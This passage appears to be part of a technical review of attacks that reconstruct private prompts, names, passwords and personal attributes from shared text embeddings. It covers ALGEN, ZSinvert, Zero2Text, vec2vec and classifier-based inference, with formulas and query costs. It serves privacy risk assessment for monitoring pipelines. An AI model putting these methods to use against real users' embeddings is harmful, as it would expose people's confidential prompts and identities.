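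Real encoders don't match this neatly, so no matrix fits every pair exactly. ALGEN uses the one with the smallest total squared error. Let each row of X be a leaked vector and the same row of Y be the attacker's own embedding of that text. Setting the derivative of ‖Y − XW‖² to zero gives XᵀXW = XᵀY, and therefore

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY

When there are fewer pairs than dimensions, XᵀX has no inverse, so the calculation uses a generalised inverse instead. This step requires no training. *SHARD* (2026) found that the same kind of calculation also undoes a secret rotation of the vectors once some pairs leak.

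With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached ROUGE-L scores between 38 and 46 on six encoders, including two of OpenAI's. Vec2text scored below 20 when Chen and colleagues trained it on the same number of pairs. ALGEN's decoder was the main limit, because it scored only 54 even on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder, which needed no translation. ALGEN's score passed 20 with 30 pairs and was about 10 with one pair. Random vectors scored 7, so a single leaked pair reveals very little. ALGEN recovered names and other entities less reliably than ordinary words, with F1 scores between 20% and 24%.

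Chen and colleagues also report cosine similarities of up to 0.95 between the translated vector and the attacker's own embedding of the true text. These are calculated before the decoder generates any text, so they don't measure how well it reconstructs the original. When Chen and colleagues tested a decoder trained on general web text on search passages, the cosine similarity stayed between 0.84 and 0.93, but ROUGE-L was only 15 to 22, about a quarter lower than with a decoder trained on similar passages.

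ROUGE-L can also understate how much an attack reveals. ALGEN reconstructed a French phrase about an organic compound that contains only carbon as "a chemical compound composed of carbon". The English version shares almost no words with the French but reveals most of the meaning.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks on vectors of search passages, using 1,000 text-vector pairs from general web text. ALGEN's ROUGE-L was between 14 and 16, and the transfer attack's was about 6. Leaked pairs therefore help an attacker most when they resemble the texts it wants to recover. This restricts a thief more than a partner who makes its own pairs by sending prompts as a customer, because the partner can choose their subject.

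### Queries but no pairs

Elaasar and Lopes treat query access as the normal case because anyone can send text to a commercial embedding service. Limiting queries would hinder vec2text, which needs about 5 million of them for training, but some attacks don't require this training.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduced ZSinvert, which searches for a text whose embedding matches the stolen one. An ordinary language model generates the text one token at a time. The attacker keeps 30 partial texts, and the model generates 30 likely next tokens for each. The attacker embeds all 900 extended texts and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. Suppose the search for the clinic's prompt has reached "Draft a letter telling". The language model might rate "John", "them" and "Maria" as equally likely to come next, but "Maria" should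 bring the embedding closest to the target.

The first pass starts from the instruction "tell me a story". Later passes use an instruction to write a sentence similar to the best one so far. A separate correction model then takes several attempts as input and generates a better guess. Zhang and colleagues trained this model in ten minutes on attempts to reconstruct 400 documents from one encoder's vectors. It also improved the results for three other encoders.

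On 32-token passages from MS MARCO, a public dataset for web search research, ZSinvert reached a token F1 between 50% and 60%. The correction model raised F1 for every encoder but lowered cosine similarity. For GTR-base, the encoder on which vec2text reached 92% exact matches, F1 rose from 32% to 54% while cosine similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the correction would appear to have failed. The search had found a text with nearly the right embedding but many wrong words. The correction model, which never receives the target vector, substituted more likely words, which made the embedding match worse.

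Zhang and colleagues also tested ZSinvert on internal emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. They gave GPT-4 each email and its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original. GPT-4 answered yes for 82% to 92% of emails, depending on the encoder. The encoder with the highest leakage rate had the lowest token F1, at 22%.

The question GPT-4 answered is a lenient test, since a reconstruction would pass if it showed only that the email was about a meeting. Some reconstructions revealed more. One was garbled but, like the original, congratulated somebody on a promotion to "MD". Another mentioned printing, St Lucie and a picture that was making money, all of which were in the original. A colleague could probably identify the original email from either one.

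ZSinvert took about 30 seconds per email on one graphics card, but it requires many queries to the encoder. Embedding 900 partial texts at each of 32 positions takes about 28,000 queries per pass. Zhang and colleagues used nine passes for the MS MARCO passages, or roughly 250,000 queries per vector. At that rate, inverting 20 vectors takes as many queries as vec2text needs for its whole training set. The queries for one vector would cost less than 50 cents at OpenAI's 2023 price, so a cap on queries would hinder this attacker far more than the price would.

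Zero2Text gets by with far fewer. Kim and colleagues' attacker also builds the text token by token, but it scores most candidates with an encoder of its own. It sends only a selection to the target encoder, and each answer gives it a new known pair. From all the pairs so far it computes a translation matrix:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

This is ALGEN's formula with an added term, and it translates in the opposite direction. X now holds the attacker's own embeddings, Y holds the target encoder's embeddings of the same texts, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ (0.1 in the experiments) penalises large entries in W, a technique called ridge regression that keeps the result stable when there are few pairs.

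The attacker uses W to estimate what the target encoder would return for the candidates it didn't send. It then ranks every candidate by a score:

score = Z(language model's rating) + c × Z(estimated similarity to the target)

Z puts the two quantities on a common scale. The weight c is the average similarity between the vectors W predicted for the latest queries and the vectors the encoder returned. Early in the search, W predicts poorly, so the language model has more influence. As W improves, the stolen vector gains influence and the attacker sends fewer queries.

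ALGEN's attacker computes one matrix from whatever pairs have leaked, whereas Zero2Text's attacker computes one for each stolen vector, using texts already close to the answer. Zero2Text therefore needs no leaked text of the right kind. Its ROUGE-L was 19 to 26 on search passages and 17 to 26 on medical abstracts. Those scores are low, but a reconstruction can miss most of the wording and still be revealing. For example, given the vector of a passage about BACnet, a communication standard for heating and ventilation equipment, Zero2Text produced a description of "a BACnet protocol, used in building automation systems". Kim and colleagues compared their results with a vec2text model trained on only 1,000 pairs, so the comparison applies to attackers with few queries, not to a fully trained vec2text.

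Zero2Text used an average of 2,180 queries per text. At that rate, an attacker would need about 22 million queries to invert 10,000 vectors, and the owner of a hosted encoder could notice and block that many. Reading one person's last ten prompts would take about 22,000 queries, which would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

### Neither queries nor pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, considered an attacker who has a large collection of vectors and knows only that they represent text, and in which language. The attacker doesn't know the encoder, cannot query it and has no text paired with any of the vectors.

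The vec2vec method relies on different encoders producing much the same pattern of distances between texts, even though the numbers in their embeddings differ. Any competent encoder, for example, places a question about tax nearer to one about invoices than to one about football. The task is like lining up two unlabelled maps of the same region, one of them rotated. If both maps show enough towns, matching the clusters and gaps aligns them, even if no town appears on both.

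The attacker embeds public texts with an encoder of its own and trains a network to translate between the two sets of vectors. The translation has three parts:

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

A₁ converts a stolen vector to a common format, T is a network that both directions share, and B₂ converts the result to the format of the attacker's encoder. F₂ does the reverse. There are no correct answers to train on, so training imposes four conditions instead:

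- A second network, which tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail.
- A vector converted to the common format and back to its own should be unchanged.
- A vector translated to the other encoder's format and back should also be unchanged, which means keeping ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² small.
- Two texts should be as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues tested the translations on batches of 8,192 texts, checking whether each translated vector was closest to the attacker's embedding of the same text. It was for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of encoders. For one pair, removing either of the last two conditions reduced the rate from 91% to zero.

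A translated vector is in the format of the attacker's own encoder, so the attacker can run ZSinvert on it without querying the unknown encoder. Jha and colleagues did this with 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of encoders, GPT-4o, asked the same generous yes-or-no question as before, judged that 80% of the reconstructions leaked something. In the published examples, an email to somebody called John about a list of trades became a phrase about future transactions and "John G", and an expense report awaiting approval became an "upcoming expense statement". The attack recovered topics and an occasional name, but nothing close to the full wording.

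The translation method also needs many vectors. Jha and colleagues normally used 1 million from each encoder. With 50,000 from the unknown encoder, 81% of translated vectors were still closest to the vector for the right text, but with 10,000 only 1% were. Each translator took one to seven days to train on a graphics card, and training often failed. For one pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs succeeded within the allotted training time.

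*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed most of these requirements. It groups each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters and matches clusters across the two sets by comparing the distances between clusters within each set. It uses the matched clusters to estimate a rough rotation from one set to the other, then refines that rotation by repeatedly matching neighbouring vectors. With about 26,000 vectors from each encoder, this took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and between 96% and 100% of the translated vectors were closest to the vector for the right text. Dar measured only the translation and did not try to recover any text.

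Both experiments gave the attacker an advantage that a real one might lack. Jha and colleagues, like Dar, took the vectors for both encoders from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia passages. The two sets shared no texts but covered the same subjects in similar proportions. Someone who steals the embeddings of flagged prompts would have to guess what public text resembles those prompts. Jha and colleagues also applied their trained translators to other kinds of text. On clinical notes, the rate of correct matches for unrelated encoders ranged from 1% to 60%. They did not test training sets that differed from each other in subject matter.

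### Finding out which encoder it is

The less demanding attacks become possible once the recipient can identify a public encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack*, published in July 2026, describes a way to work out which encoder a search system uses from only the documents it returns. Despite the paper's title, the attack does not reconstruct text.

To identify the system's encoder, the attacker sends the system a question and receives a small, unordered set of documents. The attacker then runs the same search over the same public documents with each candidate encoder and rules out those that return a different set. In experiments with 13 candidates, the system returned three documents for each of 7,433 automatically generated questions, and 1,249 of those questions were each enough to rule out every wrong candidate. With five documents, the number rose to 4,547. The method works only if the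 right encoder is among the candidates, so it cannot identify a private one.

A recipient that holds vectors can identify the encoder more easily. The number of dimensions narrows the list of candidates. If the recipient also knows the text behind one of the vectors, it can embed that text with every public encoder that outputs that many dimensions and see which one reproduces the vector.

Vec2vec needs neither access to the encoder nor leaked pairs of texts and vectors. The July paper's claim that all reconstruction attacks need one or the other is therefore wrong, unless "reconstruction" means recovering the exact wording, which vec2vec has not done. Vec2vec appeared 14 months before the paper but is not in its table. The claim is true of the six attacks in the table, which are vec2text, GEIA, the transfer attack, ZSinvert, ALGEN and Zero2Text. The table lists only leaked vectors for ALGEN,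 but ALGEN's formula needs their texts too.

### What keeping the encoder secret achieves

| Attack | Must the encoder be known? | Queries to it | Known pairs | Vectors needed | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | No | None | 8,000 (4,000 for clinical notes) | 1 | ROUGE-L 10–22; 99% of ages in clinical notes |
| ALGEN | No | None, if pairs have leaked | 1,000 | 1 | ROUGE-L 38–46; 15–22 on another kind of text |
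| ZSinvert | No, but the attacker must be able to run it | About 28,000 per pass (calculated) | None | 1 | Token F1 50–60%; some information from 82–92% of emails |
| Zero2Text | No, but the attacker must be able to run it | About 2,180 per text | None | 1 | ROUGE-L 17–26 |
| vec2vec | No | None | None | 50,000 to 1 million | Some information from up to 80% of 50 emails |
| mini-vec2vec | No | None | None | About 26,000 | Translated vectors only; no text attempted |

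The scores in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks because they come from different texts and measures. ROUGE-L and token F1 count matching words, while a language model scored the email results on meaning.

Hiding the name of a public encoder gives very little protection, because none of these attacks needs the name and a recipient with one known pair of text and embedding can identify the encoder. Limiting queries helps only if the owner hosts the encoder and nobody else has a copy. Even then, it protects a large collection of vectors better than it protects any one person's prompts.

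A private encoder that outsiders cannot query gives more protection. It rules out vec2text, ZSinvert and Zero2Text, as well as the transfer attack and ALGEN if no text-embedding pairs leak. Vec2vec remains possible, but so far it has recovered topics and fragments, whereas vec2text recovered 89% of patients' full names. This reduces the risk substantially, but the conditions are hard to maintain in monitoring. Partners that do their own matching have the encoder, and partners that are also customers can create known pairs. A service that shares embeddings of 10,000 flagged prompts a day will have shared 50,000 vectors in five days, which was enough for vec2vec to work in Jha and colleagues' tests.

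The encoder also has to stay secret for as long as anyone keeps the vectors. If someone steals the encoder, or the company releases it, any recipient who kept the old vectors can attack them with vec2text. The company could switch to a new encoder, but that would protect only later prompts, and the monitor could no longer compare those with the earlier ones.

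## How much of a real prompt comes back

In its best-known result, Vec2text recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages word for word, with each passage cut to 32 tokens. Real prompts can be shorter or hundreds of times longer, and they include questions, code, passwords and whole conversations in many languages. An attacker can recover far more from some of these than from others.

### Short instructions

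Elaasar and Lopes came closest to testing everyday prompts in a November 2026 study. They ran vec2text against GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, using 800 English texts in each of five categories. Every text was 60 to 80 characters long, about the length of "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?"

The general and health-related instructions came from a public collection of a million user instructions, and the health-related ones were selected using words such as "symptom" and "patient". The third category consists of the general instructions reworded by a language model. The other two categories are Wikipedia sentences and one- or two-line snippets of Python, JavaScript and SQL. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and stray whitespace.

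| Category | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Reworded general instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Health questions may have been easiest to recover because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes suggest this but didn't test it. The result for reworded instructions is consistent with their explanation, since the same request was harder to recover from all three encoders when it used less common words. However, the health category contains general questions and no patient records.

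Many of the failures were still revealing. None of the paper's three printed reconstructions of the diabetes question was exact, but all three mentioned type 2 diabetes. The one from OpenAI's encoder was "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how is it treated?" Someone who knew which account had sent the prompt would learn much the same from this as from the original. Elaasar and Lopes didn't count how often names, numbers or sensitive facts survived, so their results don't show how many of the other 52.6% of health questions leaked something similar. They report BERTScores above 87 out of 100 for all the prose, but a reconstruction that named the wrong disease could also score well.

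Code was recovered least accurately. A one-line Python function that adds two numbers became `def add(x, y): return return`, which doesn't run but still shows what the function was for.

A determined attacker could probably do better than these figures, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and kept only one guess at a time. Keeping several guesses quadrupled exact matches in Morris and colleagues' tests on an older OpenAI encoder. Seputis and colleagues tried up to 128 rounds of correction and 32 guesses at a time, and found that increasing either improved recovery.

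The comparisons between encoders are less certain. Elaasar and Lopes trained one inverter per encoder and give no margins of error, and a different attack might rank the encoders differently. They also ran no control in which the inverter received the wrong embedding or none. This matters more for BERTScore than for exact match, because a model guessing without the right embedding would rarely produce the full wording of a question.

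Training the inverters for all three encoders took roughly 773 hours of graphics-card time. After that, inverting 800 texts from OpenAI's encoder took only about 55 minutes on one card, or about four seconds per text.

### Text unlike the training data

Stolen prompts may look quite different from the public web pages an attacker trains on. Seputis and colleagues tested how much this matters, using an inverter that Morris and colleagues had trained on MS MARCO web search passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. They ran it on 200 texts from each of nine datasets, with 50 rounds of correction and eight guesses at a time. Six of the nine datasets appear below.

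| Text | Average tokens | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 16 | 95 | 99% |
| Tweets about the news | 24 | 58 | 80% |
| Search passages (the training dataset) | 72 | 58 | 85% |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 15 | 53% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 127 | 9 | 43% |
| News articles | 128 | 8 | 36% |

The Quora questions are the most like short prompts, and the inverter recovered them almost perfectly even though it had trained on passages from another source. Unfamiliar text did make some difference, since the tweets were a third as long as the search passages but no easier to recover. Morris and colleagues had reported higher scores for tweets (a BLEU of 81) and several other datasets. Seputis and colleagues think different versions of the inverter and different sample sizes may explain the gap.

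Inverters can also invent details when the text is unfamiliar. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) attacked a different kind of vector, a language model's hidden state at the last token of a text. A small trained network converted this state into input for a second language model, which wrote out the text in one pass. After training on Wikipedia, the attack reached a token F1 of 42% on other Wikipedia passages and 26% on short clinical summaries. It often got the general situation right but made up specifics, such as an implausible body mass index. A recipient who believed such a reconstruction could wrongly attribute a condition to a patient.

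### Passwords

Seputis and colleagues tested inversion on 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three strengths. The inverter for OpenAI's encoder recovered 36% of the easy passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones ("tribon1399") and 4% of the hard ones. The inverter for GTR-base recovered none, perhaps because it had less training data.

Each password was embedded by itself, so these rates don't show how often an attacker could recover a password from the middle of a prompt. The hard group mixes random strings with strings made of words, such as "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", and the 4% may come mostly from the ones made of words. Access keys are usually long and random, so they are probably about as hard to recover as the hardest passwords. But even a 4% chance of recovery is high for a password that still works.

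### Why longer texts are harder

On search passages embedded with text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of texts exactly at 32 tokens but only 8.0% at about 81 tokens. Seputis and colleagues recovered 8.1% at the longer length. Token F1 was still 84%, so most of the words came back, though exact copies were rare.

Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. If an inverter gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n tokens right with probability

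P(exact match) = pⁿ

If each token is recovered with 98% accuracy, 52% of 32-token texts match exactly, as do 19% of 81-token texts and 0.004% of 500-token texts. Length alone explains only part of the observed drop in exact matches from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8% at 81. The 60.9% rate implies about 98.5% accuracy per token, which would give just under 30% at 81 tokens, so the individual tokens must also have become harder to recover.

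Pooling may explain this, because when an encoder averages n token vectors, changing one of them by δ moves the average by only δ/n. If we ignore its effect on the surrounding tokens, a wrong surname therefore shifts the embedding about four times as much in a 32-token text as in a 128-token text. Mistakes are also harder to correct when there are many of them, because the embedding difference that guides vec2text's corrector combines their effects.

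A vector's size doesn't impose this limit. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a language model's input and tuned its numbers until the model reproduced a chosen text. From one such vector, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568-token book passages with at least 99% of tokens correct. For random words, the limit was 792 tokens. The vector supplied about the same amount of information in both cases, between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, but the book passages could be longer because the model could predict much of their text by itself.

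Kuratov and colleagues show that the amount of text a vector can hold depends on how predictable the text is. A long but formulaic prompt, such as a standard letter with a few blanks filled in, may be easier to recover than its length suggests. Their result doesn't mean that anyone can recover 1,568 tokens from a real embedding, because they tuned each vector for one text, whereas an encoder computes its vectors in one pass.

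As texts get longer, their topic also survives better than their wording. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the overlap in single words (ROUGE-1) fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and 256. Some of that remaining overlap must be common words such as "the". But when a language model scored whether the topic had survived, the average was still at least 0.68 out of 1 at the longer lengths. Text encoders may behave differently, but they are designed to capture what a text is about, which should make them even more likely to keep the topic.

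#### When the inverter expects another length

Seputis and colleagues found that inverters work best on texts of the length they were trained on. An inverter trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages exactly, while Morris and colleagues reported 60.9% for one trained on 32-token passages. Seputis and colleagues had no clear explanation for this.

Shortness alone was probably not the problem, since the same inverter recovered the Quora questions almost perfectly at half that length. The 32-token passages may have been harder to recover because they had been cut off, often in mid-sentence, while the questions were complete. Most prompts are complete too, so the Quora result may be a better guide to how well they can be recovered.

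A mismatch in length offers little lasting protection, because an attacker can train inverters for several lengths, run each on the stolen vector and keep the reconstruction whose embedding is closest to that vector.

### What splitting a conversation does

Many encoders accept only a limited number of tokens, so a system that embeds long conversations often has to split them. Embedding each message separately also makes a dangerous request much easier for a monitor to find. If one vector covers fifty harmless messages and one dangerous request, the request may barely affect the vector, and the monitor could miss the match.

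Splitting a conversation also removes most of the protection that its length gives. A 2,000-token conversation stored as one vector is far longer than any text that Seputis and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues tried to recover, and an attacker would probably learn little more than its subject. Split into 32-token pieces, it becomes 63 vectors. At the 60.9% recovery rate for search passages, an attacker would recover about 38 of the pieces word for word. The true number could be much lower than this calculation suggests if the text is unfamiliar or the pieces are cut mid-sentence.

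Combining the pieces could help the attacker further. If a name comes back clearly in one piece, the attacker can try it in the others. Systems that split documents often overlap neighbouring pieces so that no sentence is lost at a boundary, which gives the attacker two vectors for the overlapping words. The experiments above inverted every text separately, so they don't measure these gains.

The records of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, probably have the same weakness. A full transcript can be very long, but it consists of short commands, file names, error messages and replies. Elaasar and Lopes' results for code suggest that the commands would be hard to recover exactly, while a short user instruction would be much easier. Their study didn't include long inputs or transcripts, so these are extrapolations.

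Embedding summaries, as Clio does, only partly avoids the problem. The summaries are short and follow a similar pattern, which probably makes them easy to reconstruct.

### Prompts in other languages

Most inversion research uses English, but other languages are also vulnerable. *Text Embedding Inversion Attacks on Multilingual Language Models* (2024) tested vec2text on multilingual-e5-base, a freely available encoder, using 32-token texts from news and daily life. The table compares inverters trained on one language with a single inverter trained on all four languages.

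| Language | Inverter for that language: exact match | Shared inverter: exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| French | 54.4% | 49.6% |
| German | 47.4% | 29.6% |
| English | 12.0% | 7.4% |

The low English score seems to be partly due to the dataset, because another inverter for the same encoder recovered 35% of English Wikipedia passages. The shared inverter was trained on only about a quarter as much text in each language, yet it did nearly as well in French and Spanish. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the language of a stolen prompt.

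An inverter trained on a different language from the original text sometimes produces a translation. One trained on German turned an English headline about Donald Trump and the FBI director Andrew McCabe into German, with both names correct and one preposition wrong. Such translations score close to zero on measures that count matching words, as did ALGEN's English version of a French phrase. Chen and colleagues got more accurate scores by translating the output back into the original language. *LAGO* (2025) uses similarities between languages to improve attacks that have only a few known pairs.

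*Against All Odds* (Chen, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to 20 languages in 12 scripts. Among the 12 languages with separately trained inverters, token F1 was highest for Kazakh (66%) and Mongolian (65%), both in Cyrillic, and lowest for Chinese (29%) and Japanese (10%). The Chinese and Japanese scores are weak evidence of safety because the scoring software split those test texts into an average of only about six and three words, respectively.

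Having little training text in a language doesn't stop an attacker either, because text in a related language or the same script can help. Adding Arabic to the training data raised token F1 for Urdu from 55% to 76%. For Punjabi, the corrector failed completely when trained on Punjabi alone, but reached 77% when trained on Punjabi and Gujarati together.

### Which prompts are most exposed

The following estimates are for a recipient who can run the encoder and has trained an inverter for it. They combine results from different encoders, so their order is approximate.

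| Prompt | Likely result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short question in standard wording | Often the exact text, otherwise usually the subject | 47% exact for health questions; BLEU of 95 for Quora questions |
| Short note naming a person | Usually the name, even if other words are wrong | 89% of full names in clinical notes |
| Weak password embedded alone | Sometimes exact | 22–36%, on one of two encoders |
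| One or two lines of code | Fragments, occasionally exact | 6–10% exact |
| Paragraph of about 80 tokens | Most of the words, rarely all | 8% exact; token F1 of 84% |
| Passage of about 128 tokens | The topic and some of the words | BLEU of 8–15 |
| Long conversation in one vector | Probably the topic | Extrapolated from texts of up to 256 tokens |
| Long conversation in short pieces | Probably much of the wording | Calculated from results for short texts |

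The prompts near the top of the table can also be among the most personal, since someone who asks about a symptom or wants a message to a named person often needs only one sentence. A long prompt is less likely to be recovered in full, but a name in it may still be recovered. Zhao and colleagues found that as texts grew from 8 to 64 tokens, recovery of names and other key details fell more slowly than recovery of exact wording.

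## Learning facts about a prompt without rebuilding it

Someone who wants to know whether a prompt mentions a pregnancy doesn't need its exact wording. Zhang and colleagues say that learning some of a document's confidential content is much easier than recovering its exact text, and is a more realistic threat. A recipient can often do this without reconstructing any text, either by training a classifier on the embeddings or by guessing what the prompt says and checking the guess.

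### Words and authors

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) tried to recover a text's words, identify its author and find out whether the encoder had been trained on it.

To recover words, Song and Raghunathan's attacker embedded 200,000 sentences from books and trained a model to predict from each embedding which words the sentence contained, ignoring their order. They tested the model on 100,000 other sentences. The simplest version made a separate yes-or-no prediction for every word in the vocabulary. Depending on the encoder, 81% to 96% of the words it predicted were correct, but it found only 26% to 49% of the words in the sentences. Another version predicted words one at a time, based on those it had already predicted, and reached F1 scores of 55% to 74%. Training it on Wikipedia sentences instead of book sentences lowered those scores by only two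 to five points.

They also tested an attacker who had the encoder's internal parameters and could search directly for a small set of words whose average vector fitted the target. This attacker's best method scored between 50% and 63%. For three of the four encoders, this was lower than the score of the attacker who could only query the encoder, so hiding the parameters would have given little protection.

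Li and colleagues later found that such methods return mostly filler words, so an F1 of 60% overstates what a recipient learns. But a recipient looking for one telling word, such as "biopsy", doesn't need the other words.

To identify who wrote a sentence, the attacker trained a linear classifier on the vectors of only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. The classifier then attributed each new sentence to one of 100 to 800 authors, and Song and Raghunathan counted it right if the true author was among its top five guesses. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 100 authors. With the two most revealing encoders, the classifier was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as the alternatives, which included a neural network trained on the sentences themselves.

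The vectors were more useful than the text because the encoder had already trained on 40 million sentences, while the neural network had to learn everything from a few dozen examples per author. The encoder's training had given neighbouring sentences similar vectors, and neighbouring sentences usually have the same author. They also share characters and settings, so the classifier may have been partly recognising the book rather than the writer's style. Prompts offer fewer such clues than novels do. Still, a recipient who has a few dozen public posts by a suspected user could try the same method on shared vectors.

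### Two ways to infer an attribute

To infer attributes other than authorship, a recipient can likewise embed texts whose attribute it knows, train a classifier on the vectors and apply it to the shared ones. In *DP-Forward*, Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on the vectors of labelled film reviews. It correctly identified the film's genre for 68.7% of about 3,300 other reviews.

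Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used even simpler classifiers on vectors of more than a million Reddit comments. The classifiers predicted each writer's gender, whether they were under 25, whether they lived in the United States, and four personality traits. Personality was harder to predict than the other attributes. Financial forums were among the most revealing, possibly because people there state their circumstances directly, as in "I'm a single male".

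The other method needs no labelled examples. The recipient embeds each possible value of the attribute, such as "nurse", "teacher" and "lawyer", and picks the one whose vector is closest to the shared vector. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested this on vectors from BGE-large-en, a public encoder. Because some embedding services might refuse to embed single words, the researchers also tested an indirect version, in which the recipient first reconstructs the text with an inverter and then compares the reconstruction with the candidate values. The table shows how often each approach chose the right value, using their largest inverter and the same encoder for the comparison.

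| Attribute | Average length of text | Comparing the vector directly | Reconstructing the text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 22 words | 95% | 94% |
| Occupation | 22 words | 95% | 92% |
| Birth date | 22 words | 74% | 58% |
| Blood pressure | 54 words | 43% | 25% |
| Outcome of an emergency visit | 54 words | 54% | 50% |
| Legal term | 119 words | 76% | 55% |
| Criminal charge | 181 words | 72% | 53% |

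The last two rows matter most for long prompts. The inverter recovered little of the criminal cases' wording, but the vector still revealed the right charge in 72% of them.

The biographies were easier targets than most prompts. They were opening passages from Wikipedia, which normally state a person's nationality and occupation in the first sentence, while a prompt may only imply either one.

### Comparing the result with a plain guess

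These percentages mean little without the base rate, which here is how often a recipient would be right without the vector. In Du and colleagues' genre result, the classifier was right for 68.7% of the reviews, while calling every film an action film would be right for only 27.6%. That rule would also find all of the action films, so a high score for one category does not by itself show that the vector reveals genre.

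Zhu and colleagues report no base rates. If the emergency patients were either admitted or sent home, the 54% result would be little better than a coin toss. The 95% result for nationality would be less impressive if most of the biographies were of Americans. Birth dates are much harder to guess, so the 74% result is probably stronger evidence of a leak. For the same reason, Huang and colleagues' recovery of 99% of ages from clinical notes is more striking than their equal result for sex.

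A weak baseline can also make a result look better than it is. Agarwalla and Sayer measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers, and compared it with always giving the most common answer. For gender, the classifiers beat that baseline by 0.25 on average. But if half the comments come from women, always guessing "man" scores only 0.33, while tossing a coin scores 0.5. A gain of 0.25 would then give a score just under 0.6, less than 0.1 better than the coin. The averages also cover only forums and traits that had looked promising in earlier runs.

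Rare attributes are even easier to misjudge. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts mention a pregnancy, and a classifier correctly classifies 90% of the prompts that do and 90% of those that don't. It will flag 90 prompts that mention a pregnancy and 990 that don't, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. Its accuracy is 90%, while a rule that always answers "no" reaches 99%. The classifier still helps a snoop, because it narrows 10,000 prompts to 1,080 and misses only ten of those that mention a pregnancy.

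In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) showed how often researchers had neglected such comparisons. They examined attacks that use a trained model to fill in a missing fact about someone in a census or hospital record. In three of four settings, always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks. Predicting the missing fact from the rest of the record, without using the trained model, did about as well as the best of the earlier attacks.

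Their data were tables, not text, but the same comparison applies to shared vectors. A recipient who knows from metadata that an account belongs to a cancer clinic can guess, without the vector, that its prompts concern cancer. The right test of a pipeline is how much adding the vector to the metadata improves the recipient's guesses.

### Was the text in the training data, or among the shared vectors?

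People sometimes confuse membership inference, which concerns the encoder's training data, with the candidate test, which concerns the shared vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack*, for example, uses "membership inference in a vector database" for something much closer to a candidate test.

Song and Raghunathan tested membership inference on encoders that they had trained on pairs of neighbouring sentences. Their attacker embedded two such sentences and guessed that the encoder had trained on them if their vectors were unusually similar. The attack's advantage is the share of training texts it identified minus the share of other texts it wrongly flagged, so random guessing scores 0. The advantage stayed below 0.1 for single pairs of sentences, but reached 0.3 for whole books with unusual wording when the attacker also had some labelled examples to learn from. An attacker with that advantage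 might, for instance, identify 65% of the training books while wrongly flagging 35% of the others.

Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, did better against word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. Training on a text moves the vectors of its neighbouring words closer together. Emails from late 2020, for example, would have moved "remote" and "work" closer. To test whether particular emails were in the training data, the attacker trains many word embeddings, half with those emails and half without, and finds the pairs of words whose distance differs most between the two groups. The attacker then checks those pairs in the target embedding. With embeddings trained on 10,000 Enron emails, the attack was right about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also worked when the attacker used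 another company's emails to prepare, so it didn't need a sample of the real training data.

Tragoudaras and colleagues report that an attacker can recover sensitive information about the data used to train popular sentence encoders. *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model that links text with other media was trained on a particular person's data. The test uses only a written description of that person.

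The candidate test matters more for monitoring than membership inference does, because most monitored users have never contributed to the encoder's training data, and a recipient can still test guesses about their prompts. Membership inference becomes relevant if the company trains or updates its encoder on users' prompts. Giving partners the encoder could then expose people whose vectors the company never shared.

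### Finding one name among a thousand

Suppose a recipient holds the vector of a prompt from a company with 1,000 employees and suspects that the prompt says "Draft a warning letter to ___ about repeated lateness." The recipient writes 1,000 versions, each with a different employee's name, embeds them and ranks them by similarity to the shared vector. Embedding all the versions would cost about a tenth of a cent at OpenAI's 2023 price.

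The scores below are invented. The true name is Maria Lopez. In the last column, the recipient has guessed the wording slightly wrong, as "Write to ___ about arriving late again."

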